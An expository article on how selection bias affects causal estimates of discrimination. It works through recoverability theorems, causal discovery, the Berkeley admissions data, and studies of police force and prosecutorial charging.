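In simulations with about 3,000 records left after selection, the estimators came closer to the truth than methods that ignored selection. Another test used real body-mass and diabetes records from All of Us, a large American health database, with an added artificial outcome whose true effect was known. The estimators considerably reduced the bias in that test but did not remove it. The theory covers continuous outcomes. A yes-or-no decision such as admission has no tails to examine, and many combinations of treatment and selection could produce the same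 rate for each group.

### What outside data can recover

Bareinboim and colleagues rely on the causal graph instead of weights or assumptions about shape. Their basic theorem requires selection to be independent of the outcome given the predictors. The admissions file does not meet this condition with sex as the only predictor, but it does with sex and qualifications together. The admission rates of 80 and 20 per cent therefore apply to all 2,000 people, including those who never applied.

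To obtain an overall rate for each sex, the analyst also needs to know how many people in the population are well qualified. The applicants give the wrong answer for both sexes. A second theorem allows an outside source to supply the missing share:

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = a, U = u, S = 1) × P(U = u | A = a), summed over the values u.

The first factor comes from the file, and the second could come from a national examination that everybody took. With half of each sex well qualified, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50 per cent for both women and men. The theorem requires that A and U together make Y independent of S. The newspaper survey does not meet this condition, so knowing everyone's qualifications would not remove its selection bias.

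A third theorem concerns causal effects. Suppose the attribute does not affect the covariates U. The analyst can then calculate P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) by averaging the file's rates over the population distribution of U, under three conditions:

- U blocks every path between A and Y that begins with an arrow into A.
- A and U together make Y independent of S.
- The analyst has measurements of U both in the file and for the population.

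If the attribute affects some of the covariates, those covariates must also be independent of the outcome Y given the attribute and the remaining covariates. This excludes most mediators, since a mediator affects Y.

Without outside data, the requirements are stricter. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* describes a 2015 condition by Bareinboim and Jin Tian. It concerns Y and every variable that still leads to Y after A is deleted from the graph. If any of these also leads to S, the population rates under an intervention on A are not recoverable. Qualifications lead to both admission and application, so these rates cannot be recovered from the admissions file even when it records qualifications. If the gap were zero at each level of U, an analyst could still infer that the average effect is zero. But if the committee disadvantaged well-qualified women by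 20 points and other women by nothing, the analyst could not calculate the average disadvantage from the file alone.

If an effect is not recoverable from the observed data, no estimator can fix that. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) therefore derives assumptions that make an effect recoverable before proposing a regression method to estimate it.

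### Effects among the people in the data

Someone who accuses a committee of discrimination may care only about the people who actually applied, but the answer can still depend on whether we select people before or after imagining the change whose effect we want to know. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, call the comparison that selects people after the change the net treatment difference. For a workplace programme meant to reduce sick days that also persuades some employees to stay, it compares sick days among the staff the firm would have if everyone took part with sick days among the staff it would have if nobody did.

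Mathur and Shpitser stress that the net treatment difference is not, in general, a causal effect, because it compares different people. In the admissions example, the average effect of sex is zero both in the population and among the 900 actual applicants. The net treatment difference is still −20 points, because an all-female population would produce fewer well-qualified applicants than an all-male one.

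An analyst who has recorded U can find the effect among actual applicants without outside data. *Bounding bias due to selection* (2018) shows that averaging over the distribution of U in the selected group is enough, provided that potential outcomes are independent of the attribute given U among the selected. Of the 900 applicants, 450 are well qualified. Averaging each sex's admission rates over that mix gives 50 per cent for both and a ratio of 1, compared with 0.67 in the raw data. If U is unmeasured, the analyst can at best find a range for the effect.

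Newer work examines when the selected data determine an effect in the selected group. Abouei, Mokhtarian and Kiyavash (2023), in *s-ID*, named this the s-identification problem and solved it for graphs in which the analyst has recorded every variable. Their example is the effect of a public smoking ban on lung cancer, using data only from countries with young populations. Age affects both the ban and cancer rates. The data determine the effect for these countries but not for the world. If researchers instead choose countries by smoking rate, the data do not determine the effect even for the chosen countries, because the ban influences smoking and therefore which countries are in the data.

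For a single cause A, Abouei and colleagues prove that the effect is identified if and only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- A does not affect selection, directly or indirectly.
- Once we delete every arrow that leaves A, the graph makes A and Y independent given S.

When the second condition holds, the algorithm returns the rate of Y at each value of A in the selected data. Sex always meets that condition if nothing in the model causes it, because deleting its outgoing arrows removes all its connections. The algorithm would therefore classify the effect in the admissions example as identified and return the raw 20-point gap.

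That answer is mathematically correct, but the identified quantity is the net treatment difference, because it is defined by changing everyone's sex first and selecting applicants afterwards. Abouei and colleagues give a graph in which a variable has no effect in the population but does have an effect, in this sense, in the sub-population. A person who took "identified" to mean that the committee's treatment of women was now known would wrongly conclude that a fair committee had discriminated.

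Analysts cannot avoid these complications by treating the selected group as a population of its own. *Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables* (2024), which extends s-identification to graphs with unmeasured variables, explains that leaving S out of the graph invalidates the usual rules for calculating effects. Even where an effect is identified both with and without selection, the formula derived without selection can give the wrong value for the selected group.

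### Causal discovery algorithms

All the methods so far require the analyst to supply a graph or a model, whereas causal discovery algorithms search for graphs that fit the data. The well-known algorithm Fast Causal Inference (FCI) allows for unmeasured common causes. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013; first presented in 1995) explains how to interpret FCI's results when the data also come from a selected sample.

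FCI tests which variables are independent, either unconditionally or given some of the others. It draws an edge between two variables if they remain dependent whatever it conditions on. It then marks each end of the edge with an arrowhead or a tail if every graph that fits the data has that mark there, and with a circle otherwise.

If a file records only sex (A) and promotion (Y), the resulting graph is A o–o Y, with a circle at each end of the edge. This edge is consistent with an effect in either direction, a common cause, or selection. Spirtes and colleagues conclude that such an edge gives no further information about the causal relationship.

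An analyst might add the background knowledge that nothing causes sex (A), which rules out every connection that begins with an arrow into A. This leaves both the direct link A → Y and the path A → S ← U → Y. Both start with an arrow out of A and end with an arrow into Y, so the edge between A and Y has the same marks at its ends in either case.

With more variables, FCI can sometimes identify an effect. Suppose a file records four: distance from a training centre, the result of a lottery for free places, hours of training, and a test score. In the file, distance and the lottery result are independent, each is associated with hours of training, and neither helps to predict the score once we know those hours. FCI then draws an arrow from training to the score. Under its assumptions, the arrow shows that training affects the score, even if there are unmeasured causes and selection. This conclusion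 depends on the independence of distance and the lottery result. Both lead into training, so if training affected who was in the file, selection would have made them dependent.

Spirtes and colleagues prove a general version. If FCI finds a chain of arrows from one variable to another, the first causes the second and does not affect selection. So when sex affects who enters the data, FCI cannot establish an arrow from sex to the outcome from correct independence tests alone, however badly the decider treats women. Datasets about discrimination also seldom contain a variable that plays the lottery's role, because they record no causes of people's sex or race.

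FCI assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. If a firm disadvantaged women and selection exactly offset the gap, the algorithm would find no association and draw no edge. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation can look the same in a finite sample.

Selection sometimes leaves a special pattern in the data that reveals it, as Bareinboim and colleagues mention. In the simplest case, four variables form a ring in which each is associated with its two neighbours but independent of the variable opposite once we know both neighbours. Sex and a single outcome are only two variables, so they cannot form such a ring. Faster algorithms have the same limits. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) presents one that finds the direct causes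 and effects of a chosen variable without reconstructing the whole graph, and proves that it recovers everything about that variable that a search of the whole graph could identify.

Many discovery algorithms assume there is no selection, and so did the earlier methods for calculating effects from FCI's output, as Chen and Mooij observe. If an algorithm also assumes there are no unmeasured common causes, only A → Y or Y → A can explain an association between two variables. Promotion does not change anyone's sex, so only A → Y remains. An analyst would draw this arrow from the survey of promotions in all four worlds that fit the replies, including the one where the firm ignores sex.

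An algorithm that assumes no selection but allows two-headed arrows gives a more useful result. Chen and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, analysts can run it unchanged on selected data and read its output as a graph of the selected people. A directed edge A → Y then represents an effect of A on Y within that fixed group, even if A affects selection. A two-headed arrow may come from selection alone.

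But the conditions can exclude the most plausible case. BANG, an algorithm that Chen and colleagues discuss, recovers a unique graph from linear data with non-normal noise, but only if no pair of variables has both a directed edge and a two-headed arrow between them. If a firm disadvantages women and selection exaggerates the pay gap in the data, the graph has both kinds of arrow between sex and pay.

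## Berkeley admissions and the problem of holding a mediator fixed

Step 4 of the argument from a disparity to a discriminator is to hold the mediators fixed and treat any remaining association as a direct effect. The best-known attempt to do this concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Overall, women were admitted at a much lower rate than men, but the difference almost disappeared when statisticians compared men and women who had applied to the same department.

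### The 1973 admissions

Eugene Hammel, an associate dean at Berkeley, analysed the university's graduate admissions because he worried that the government would cut its funding over bias. He found a strong association between sex and admission but could not find the departments responsible. The statistician Peter Bickel recalled telling him that the two findings were compatible, in an interview with Ritov, *A Random Walk with Drift* (2011).

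*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications to Berkeley. The university admitted 3,738 of the 8,442 men (44 per cent) and 1,494 of the 4,321 women (35 per cent). If it had admitted men and women at the same overall rate, about 277 more women would have got in, a shortfall far too large to put down to chance. But individual departments made most of the decisions. Of the 85 departments that allowed a comparison, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected (26 fewer in total), while six admitted significantly fewer men (64 fewer in total).

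The explanation was that women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2 per cent of the applicants to mechanical engineering. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* lists the admission rates for Berkeley's six largest departments. The combined rates in the last row come from *The quantification of Simpsons paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* (2021).

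| Department | Male applicants | Female applicants | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 44.5% | 30.4% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, yet their combined rate was 14 percentage points lower than the men's. About half of the men and 7 per cent of the women applied to department A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

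Bickel and his co-authors then calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted women at the same rate as its applicants in general. The total was 1,433, which is 60 fewer than the number of women who actually got in. They concluded that there was a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women, and that the admissions committees seemed "quite fair on the whole". They attributed the overall gap to earlier stages of education, which steered women towards more crowded fields. (Whether anyone at Berkeley was responsible for where women applied is a separate question.)

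### Averaging over departments

Suppose for now that nothing unmeasured affects both department choice and admission, and that selection plays no part. The gap within each department is then a controlled direct effect, and the six in the table range from a 20-point advantage for women in department A to a 4-point disadvantage in department E.

To get a single figure, an analyst has to choose how to weight the departments. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights each department by its total number of applicants, which gives adjusted admission rates of 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women, a 4-point advantage for women.

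Judea Pearl instead imagined that the women kept their preferences between departments but changed the sex on their application forms. His version weights the departments by where women applied, which makes women's advantage about zero. Weighting by where men applied makes it 7 percentage points. Both figures are natural direct effects, with different baselines. They differ mainly because department A, where women did much better than men, received 31 per cent of the men's applications and only 6 per cent of the women's.

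An average near zero can also hide opposite biases. Bickel and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary departments, machismatics and social warfare. If machismatics admits 50 too few women and social warfare admits 50 too many, the paper's measure of bias for the whole campus is zero.

### Kruskal's objection

The statistician William Kruskal raised a more basic problem in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. A comparison within departments can mislead if something unmeasured affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Kruskal's example was the applicant's state of residence, according to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025). They add another possible cause, technical skills that a particular department looks for.

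Sex (A) affects admission (Y) through department (M), and an unmeasured cause (U) affects both department and admission. Department is therefore a mediator on the path A → M → Y and a collider on the path A → M ← U → Y. Comparing men and women within one department blocks the causal path through M but opens the non-causal path through U. This can happen even if the data include everyone who applied or might have applied.

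In an invented example, a university has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and half of each group live in the state. Every department admits 60 per cent of in-state applicants and 30 per cent of the others, regardless of sex. Men have a 60 per cent chance of choosing engineering wherever they live. Women have a 40 per cent chance of choosing it if they live in the state and a 10 per cent chance if they don't.

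| Applicants | In-state | Out-of-state | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, men | 300 | 300 | 45% |
| Engineering, women | 200 | 50 | 54% |
| Other departments, men | 200 | 200 | 45% |
| Other departments, women | 300 | 450 | 42% |

The university admits 45 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women overall, so the raw comparison correctly suggests that sex makes no difference. Adjusting for department creates an apparent advantage of 9 points for women in engineering and an apparent disadvantage of 3 points elsewhere. Something similar might explain part of the 20-point gap in Berkeley's department A. 108 women applied there, compared with 825 men, and those women may have been unusually strong candidates.

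Step 4 is wrong here because observing an applicant's department is different from setting it. If someone sent all 2,000 applicants to engineering, half of each sex would be in-state and engineering would admit 45 per cent of both. The controlled direct effect requires that comparison. Pearl proposed intervening on department choice at Berkeley rather than conditioning on it, but nobody can do that with old records. An analyst who had recorded residence could get the right answer by comparing men and women with the same department and residence. Otherwise the analyst has to assume that no unrecorded factor affects both department choice and admission.

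Bickel and colleagues did state an assumption of this kind. They supposed that men and women applying to the same discipline did not differ in intelligence, skill, qualifications or anything else that could legitimately affect admission. They thought this could in theory be tested using examination scores and undergraduate grades, but that the practical difficulties were enormous. Later in the article they called the assumption "clearly false in its most extensive sense", because women and men had not been equally prepared for some fields, especially those that required mathematics.

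Other causal explanations also fit the data. In *Simpson's Paradox*, Zaman (2020) describes a university that admits people on test scores alone. He argues that if sex affects both scores and the choice of department, this university can produce the same numbers as one whose departments treat men and women differently.

### Equal rates that hide a penalty

The applicants at Berkeley were also a selected group. The university received about 15,000 applications, but applicants later withdrew some or moved them to another term. The study included the 12,763 that were complete enough for a decision. Nobody knows how many people considered applying and decided against it. If that decision depended on both sex and qualifications, the path A → S ← U → Y is open within every department, in addition to the one Kruskal described.

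This path can make a biased department look fair. Suppose 300 men and 300 women might apply to a department, and 100 of each are well qualified. All the men apply. The department has a reputation for turning women away, so all the well-qualified women apply but only 50 of the other 200 do. The reputation is deserved:

| Applicants | Number | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-qualified men | 100 | 80 | 80% |
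| Other men | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All men | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Well-qualified women | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Other women | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All women | 150 | 60 | 40% |

The department admits 40 per cent of each sex, although a woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than that of an equally qualified man at both levels of qualification. One third of the male applicants are well qualified, compared with two thirds of the female applicants, and this difference exactly offsets the penalty. The method Bickel and colleagues used would not detect the penalty, because the department admitted 60 women, which is the expected number.

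If everyone had applied, the department would have admitted 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, an odds ratio of 3/8. The selection factor is 8/3, so the observed odds ratio is 3/8 × 8/3 = 1. A partial offset is more plausible than an exact one, and it could shrink a large penalty to a gap too small to detect in a department with 25 female applicants. The Berkeley data do not include applicants' qualifications, so we cannot tell from them whether anything like this happened.

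Equal admission rates for men and women can hide a direct link between sex and admission, even without selection or an unmeasured common cause. Bhadane and colleagues give a mathematical example that amounts to a committee tossing a fair coin for each applicant. In a given department, the committee admits men and rejects women on heads, and does the reverse on tails. Half of each sex get in, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different and their department the same.

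### The instrumental-variable inequalities

Bhadane and colleagues asked what the Berkeley data can show once we allow for Kruskal's objection. In their model, sex may affect department and admission, department may affect admission, and unmeasured causes may affect both department and admission. They assume that sex shares no causes with the other variables and that there is no selection.

If we delete the direct link A → Y from this model, sex can affect admission only through department. Sex is then what economists call an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by way of some treatment and is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. The lottery for training places in the earlier example of causal discovery was also an instrument. Pearl proved in 1995 that data from any such model must satisfy certain inequalities. For each department m,

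P(M = m, Y = 1 | A = 0) + P(M = m, Y = 0 | A = 1) ≤ 1,

and the same must hold with the sexes exchanged. The first term is the share of all men who applied to department m and got in. The second is the share of all women who applied to it and were unsuccessful.

To see why, suppose there is no direct link between sex and admission, so whether a person would get into department m doesn't depend on their sex. Let q be the share of people who would get in if they applied. Without selection or a common cause, q is the same for men and women. The men who applied and got in are among those who would get in, so they make up at most q of all men. The women who applied and were rejected are among those who would not, so they make up at most 1 − q of all women. The two shares therefore add up to at most 1.

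Suppose 70 per cent of all men apply to engineering and get in, while 60 per cent of all women apply to engineering and are rejected. If sex had no direct effect on admission, at least 70 per cent of people would have to be admissible to engineering and at least 60 per cent inadmissible. These shares add up to 130 per cent, but they can't exceed 100, so sex must affect the decision directly. The 30-point excess is the minimum size of the effect, so being a woman must lower the chance of getting into engineering by at least 30 points on average.

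The Berkeley data are far from violating the inequalities. In the six largest departments, the highest sum is 26 per cent, in department C, where 4 per cent of all male applicants applied and were admitted and 21 per cent of all female applicants applied and were rejected. To allow for chance, Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of proportions that were plausible given the counts, and none violated the inequalities. They also proved that, with two sexes, two possible decisions and any finite number of departments, some model without a direct link reproduces the data exactly whenever the inequalities hold.

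Other models with a direct link reproduce the same data, so Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these three variables. They also give a formula for the range of direct effects that the data allow in each department. The range is narrowest in department C, where being a woman could change the chance of admission by anything from −81 to +74 percentage points.

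Berkeley would have passed the test whatever its admissions committees had done, so the result is not very surprising. A department's sum can exceed 100 per cent only if the share of men who apply to it and the share of women who apply to it together exceed 100 per cent. In the six-department file, 12 per cent of the men and 32 per cent of the women applied to Department C. If it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would have been 44 per cent, the highest that any of the six departments could have reached.

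The test has this weakness because the model is so general. When a department attracts only a small part of each sex, the men who apply might all be people it would admit regardless of sex, and the women might all be people it would reject regardless of sex. The model permits this explanation even for a department that rejected every woman, though few people would believe it. The test is more likely to find a direct link when most people of both sexes apply to the same department.

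Allowing for unmeasured causes can also overturn a finding of unfairness. Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, which awarded the distinction *cum laude* to 6.57 per cent of the men and 3.68 per cent of the women. The gap persisted within academic fields, so an analyst who assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both field and distinction would conclude that the awards were unfair. Without that assumption, the data satisfy the test's inequalities, and whether the awards were unfair is again undecidable.

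In the later paper *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2026) recommend tests with a third verdict, "unidentifiable", alongside rejecting a hypothesis and not rejecting it. An ordinary test for a direct link, of the kind used on the Berkeley data, can reject the hypothesis that there is no such link. If the test doesn't reject that hypothesis, it supports only the verdict "unidentifiable".

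### Allowing for selection

Bhadane and colleagues assumed no selection in their 2025 analysis, but they remark that dropping this assumption would not change their conclusion. Allowing for selection adds models to the set considered and removes none. The smaller set already contains two models that fit the data, one with a direct link and one without, so the larger set contains them too.

That reasoning is correct for the conclusion they reached. The file they used contains only 4,526 of the 12,763 applicants, chosen by department, and the reasoning covers this selection too. With all the applicants included, department C would account for 4 per cent of the men and 14 per cent of the women. Its sum could not exceed 18 per cent, and neither could the sum for any of the smaller departments outside the file. The full data therefore also satisfy the inequalities.

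A finding of discrimination could still be wrong despite the remark. Suppose again that the sum for engineering is 130 per cent, but that the department ignores sex and admits every skilled applicant and nobody else. This is possible if 70 per cent of the men in the file are skilled and chose engineering, while 60 per cent of the women in the file are unskilled and chose engineering, perhaps because a rival university had recruited most of the skilled women. The proof of the inequality requires q to be the same for men and women, and selection can make it different, so a violation no longer establishes a direct link once selection is possible.

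The range of −81 to +74 points for the direct effect in department C assumes no selection. If we drop that assumption, the range for the wider group of people who might have applied can only stay the same or grow.

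## Police records and the dispute over what they can show

Researchers who study police violence have less complete data than the statisticians at Berkeley, whose file included the applicants the university rejected. Police records cover only the people officers stopped, because usually nobody records the people an officer sees and lets pass. The decision to stop someone may itself have depended on their race.

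A prominent 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer drew on police records, including about five million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013. Fryer compared how often officers used force against stopped civilians of different races, adjusting for details such as age, precinct and the civilian's behaviour. He reported racial bias in non-lethal force but none in lethal force. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that comparisons like this one understate discrimination if officers stop minority civilians more readily. They say this happens even after adjusting for every difference between the situations in which officers encounter each group.

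### Four kinds of encounter

Knox and his co-authors study encounters, which are occasions when an officer sees a civilian. They define the effect of race by imagining the civilian replaced with someone of another race, in the same place at the same time, doing the same thing. This definition avoids the question of what it would mean to change a person's race. It also leaves out anything that happened before the encounter, such as a decision to send more officers to Black neighbourhoods.

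Let A = 1 if the civilian belongs to a minority, S = 1 if the officer stops the civilian, and Y = 1 if the officer uses force. The stop is a mediator because race can affect force through it, and it also determines who is in the data. The graph contains A → Y, A → S → Y and S ← U → Y, where U is the officer's suspicion or sense of threat. Analyzing only cases with S = 1 opens the path A → S ← U → Y.

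Encounters fall into four classes, depending on whether the officer would stop a civilian of each race:

| Class | Stops a minority civilian? | Stops a white civilian? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | Yes | Yes | Assault |
| Anti-minority stop | Yes | No | Jaywalking |
| Anti-white stop | No | Yes | Probably rare |
| Never stop | No | No | Nothing suspicious |

Nobody can tell from the record of a minority civilian's stop whether the stop depended on race, because the record does not show whether the officer would have stopped a white civilian in the same situation.

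Suppose officers see 1,000 minority civilians and 1,000 white civilians. In each group, 100 are committing an assault, 100 are jaywalking, and the rest are doing nothing of interest. Officers stop everyone who commits an assault, but they stop jaywalkers only if they are minority civilians.

| Encounter | Minority civilians stopped | Force used | White civilians stopped | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
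| Assault | 100 | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| Jaywalking | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All stops | 200 | 70 (35%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

Officers discriminate against minority civilians twice, first in deciding whom to stop and then in deciding whether to use force. Yet they seem to treat white civilians slightly worse, because the records show force in 35 per cent of minority stops and 40 per cent of white stops. These rates are misleading because the white civilians in the records have all committed an assault, while half of the minority civilians were only jaywalking.

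How large the true effect is depends on which question we ask. Suppose that if officers did stop white jaywalkers, they would use force against 10 per cent of them. Write Y(a, s) for what would happen if the civilian's race were a and the stop decision were s, and S(a) for the decision the officer would make about a civilian of race a. Four different averages then have a claim to be "the effect of race":

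- The total effect in all encounters averages Y(1, S(1)) − Y(0, S(0)) over all 2,000 sightings. Force follows 7 per cent of sightings of minority civilians and 4 per cent of sightings of white civilians, so the effect is 3 points.
- The total effect among the stopped averages the same difference over the 300 stops. Race adds 10 points in each of the 200 assault stops. In the 100 jaywalking stops it adds 20 points, because an officer would have let a white jaywalker go. The average is 13 points.
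- The total effect among stopped minority civilians covers only their 200 stops, half of them for assault and half for jaywalking. It is 15 points.
- The direct effect among the stopped averages Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), which keeps the stop in place when the race changes. It is 10 points for both assault and jaywalking, so it is 10 points overall.

Knox and colleagues complain that studies of policing often do not say which of these quantities they are trying to estimate. In this example all four are positive, but the gap in the records is −5 points, so it has the wrong sign as an estimate of any of them.

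### Why the records understate discrimination

Knox and colleagues derive the direction of the error from four assumptions:

1. *Mandatory reporting.* Officers use force only on people they stop, and the records include every such stop.
2. *Monotonicity.* There are no anti-white stops. An officer might break this rule by stopping a white person in a Black neighbourhood on the assumption that they had come to buy drugs. Leaving out all stops for suspected drug deals did not change the New York results much. Manhunts, which *Post-treatment problems* (2025) considers, could be another exception if police are looking for a white suspect.
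3. *Relative non-severity.* For civilians of a given race, force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in anti-minority stops.
4. *Treatment ignorability.* Among encounters with the same recorded covariates, race is as good as random. This fails if, for example, officers carry more weapons when they patrol minority neighbourhoods and the analyst has not adjusted for neighbourhood.

Under these assumptions, the gap in the records is smaller than all three effects among stopped people, except in some edge cases. To estimate the total effects correctly without correction, an analyst would have to assume that officers never stop anyone because of race. For the direct effect, it would be enough to assume that always-stop encounters and anti-minority stops lead to force equally often. Knox and colleagues find both assumptions implausible. They argue that an officer's sense of threat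 affects both the decision to stop someone and the use of force, and that officers' reports seldom capture it.

The correction is simplest for stopped minority civilians. Let ρ be the share of their stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. Then

effect among stopped minority civilians = gap in the records + ρ × force rate among stopped white civilians.

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the effect is −5 + 0.5 × 40, or 15 percentage points. The raw comparison treats all 200 stopped minority civilians as if they would have faced a 40 per cent risk of force had they been white. But 100 of them would not have been stopped, so they would have faced no risk.

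For everyone who was stopped, the same method gives only a range, because it also requires knowing how often officers would have used force against the 100 white civilians if they had been minority civilians. These were all assault encounters, and the records do not separate assaults from jaywalking among minority civilians. The third assumption implies that the rate is at least 35 per cent, the average for all minority stops. It can be at most 70 per cent, the rate if all 70 uses of force against minority civilians occurred in their 100 assault encounters. The effect for white civilians therefore lies between −5 and +30 points. Combining this with the 15 points for minority civilians gives a range of 8 to 20 points, which contains the true value of 13.

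An analyst needs a value for ρ to do any of this, but police records alone barely narrow it down, since any value from zero up to, but not including, 1 could produce the same records.

### The New York stops again

Knox and colleagues took their value of ρ from a 2007 study of New York by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, which compared stops with previous arrests in each precinct. They calculated from its results that differences in crime, as measured by those arrests, could not explain 32 per cent of stops of Black civilians. They consider this figure conservative because earlier discrimination may have inflated the arrest counts.

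A 2016 study by Goel, Rao and Shroff provides a check on the share of anti-minority stops, meaning stops that officers would not have made had the civilian been white. Officers found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8 per cent of stops of white civilians but only 2.5 per cent of stops of similarly situated Black civilians. Suppose that always-stop encounters, in which officers would stop a civilian of either race, also produce evidence 3.8 per cent of the time when the civilian is Black. Those encounters can then make up at most 2.5/3.8, or 66 per cent, of stops of Black civilians, because a larger share would push the overall rate above 2.5 per cent. Under that assumption, at least 34 per cent of stops of Black civilians must be anti-minority stops.

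Knox and colleagues reran Fryer's regressions and corrected the results with the 32 per cent figure. The table shows how many extra uses of force per 1,000 stops they attribute to race, after adjusting for Fryer's main set of covariates:

| Minimum level of force | Black civilians, uncorrected | Black civilians, corrected | Hispanic civilians, uncorrected | Hispanic civilians, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
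| Laying hands on the civilian | 23.5 | 87.0 to 96.7 | 15.4 | 78.9 to 88.3 |
| Handcuffs | 4.0 | 16.6 to 19.1 | 0.4 | 13.1 to 15.3 |
| Drawing a weapon | 1.5 | 4.7 to 5.3 | −0.1 | 3.1 to 3.7 |

Knox and colleagues also found another problem in Fryer's method. When his study examined a serious kind of force, it dropped every stop in which officers had used a lesser kind, instead of counting it as a stop without serious force. In the analysis of batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8 per cent of all uses of force. Knox and colleagues kept these stops in. The problem doesn't affect the analysis that counts force of every kind together.

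Officers used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in these records. The uncorrected method implies that about 75,000 of those incidents, or 10 per cent, would not have happened if the civilian had been white. The corrected figure is about 307,000, or 39 per cent.

The difference of 232,000 incidents comes entirely from ρ. If the true share of anti-minority stops were half as large, the correction would be too, and the total would be about 191,000, or a quarter of all uses of force. The reanalysis gives good reason to think that the uncorrected figures are too low, but the 39 per cent figure is much less certain, because it depends on treatment ignorability and on ρ, which nobody has observed directly.

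### Two deciders

In some settings, one person selects the cases and researchers want to measure discrimination by another. For example, police officers decide whom to arrest, and then a prosecutor reads the file and decides whom to charge. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers can measure discrimination by the prosecutor even if the arrests were discriminatory.

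Following a suggestion by Greiner and Rubin, they replace the single variable for race with two, one for race as the officer perceives it and one for race as the prosecutor perceives it. The arrest comes after the officer's perception but before the prosecutor's. In principle, someone could change the stated race in the file after the arrest and before the prosecutor reads it, without affecting who had been arrested.

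The quantity they want is the average difference such a change would make among people who were in fact arrested. Write Z for race as the prosecutor perceives it, X for the recorded covariates, and Y(z) for the charging decision if the prosecutor perceives race z. The second-stage effect is then the average of Y(Black) − Y(white) among cases with S = 1. Two conditions are enough to identify it:

- *Subset ignorability:* among arrested people with the same X, the potential decisions Y(z) are independent of Z.
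- *Overlap:* for every value of X in the data, the arrested people include both Black and white people.

The analyst can then compare charging rates between Black and white people at each value of X, and average the differences over the values of X among everyone arrested. Matching and regression already try to do this. Gaebler and colleagues explain what the result means and when it is correct.

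The method was tested on simulated drug arrests. Officers in the simulation were more likely to arrest Black people and to report them as dealing drugs. The prosecutor saw only race, criminal record and the officer's report, and was more likely to charge Black people by a set amount, between 20 and 40 percentage points. An analyst with all the prosecutor's information estimated this amount correctly on average, however discriminatory the arrests were. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value 94 to 96 per cent of the time.

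Without the officer's report, the estimates were too low, and the intervals contained the true value at most 30 per cent of the time. In the simulation, Black people whom officers observed were less likely to be dealing, so those arrested had less incriminating reports on average. The chosen settings imply an error of only about 2 percentage points, but each dataset had 100,000 simulated people, which made the intervals narrow enough to miss the true value.

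Gaebler and colleagues then studied felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their analysis of race covers 25,918 cases (the paper's introduction gives a figure of about 20,000). Prosecutors charged 51 per cent of Black arrestees and 50 per cent of white arrestees. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offence, location and other details, the charging rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. In a separate analysis of 34,871 cases, men's adjusted charging rate was 2.5 points higher than women's.

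The data lacked some of what prosecutors saw, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably does not hold exactly. An unmeasured factor as influential as criminal history could not reverse the sign of either estimate, but one as influential as the alleged offence could reverse the sign for race. In the extreme case of a missing factor as influential as everything recorded except the alleged offence combined, the effect of race could exceed 13 percentage points. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that race and sex had limited effects on charging in this county. That seems reasonable for sex. For race, the estimate is so close to zero that its sign means little, and the case for a small effect depends on how complete the data were.

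A small effect of race on charging decisions also doesn't show whether the arrests were discriminatory. Among 1,637 drug possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly the same rate, but 62 per cent of the people they charged were Black, a much larger share than in the county's population.

### The assumption in dispute

In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) reply to an early version of this argument that also covered police violence. They accept that subset ignorability would justify the usual regressions, but deny that anyone has good reason to believe it holds when officers discriminate in making stops.

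In studies of police use of force, the assumption is that among stopped civilians with the same recorded covariates, race is independent of Y(a, 1), the force an officer would use on them if they were of race a. Treatment ignorability is a similar assumption about everyone an officer sees. The dispute is over whether this independence still holds after officers have chosen whom to stop.

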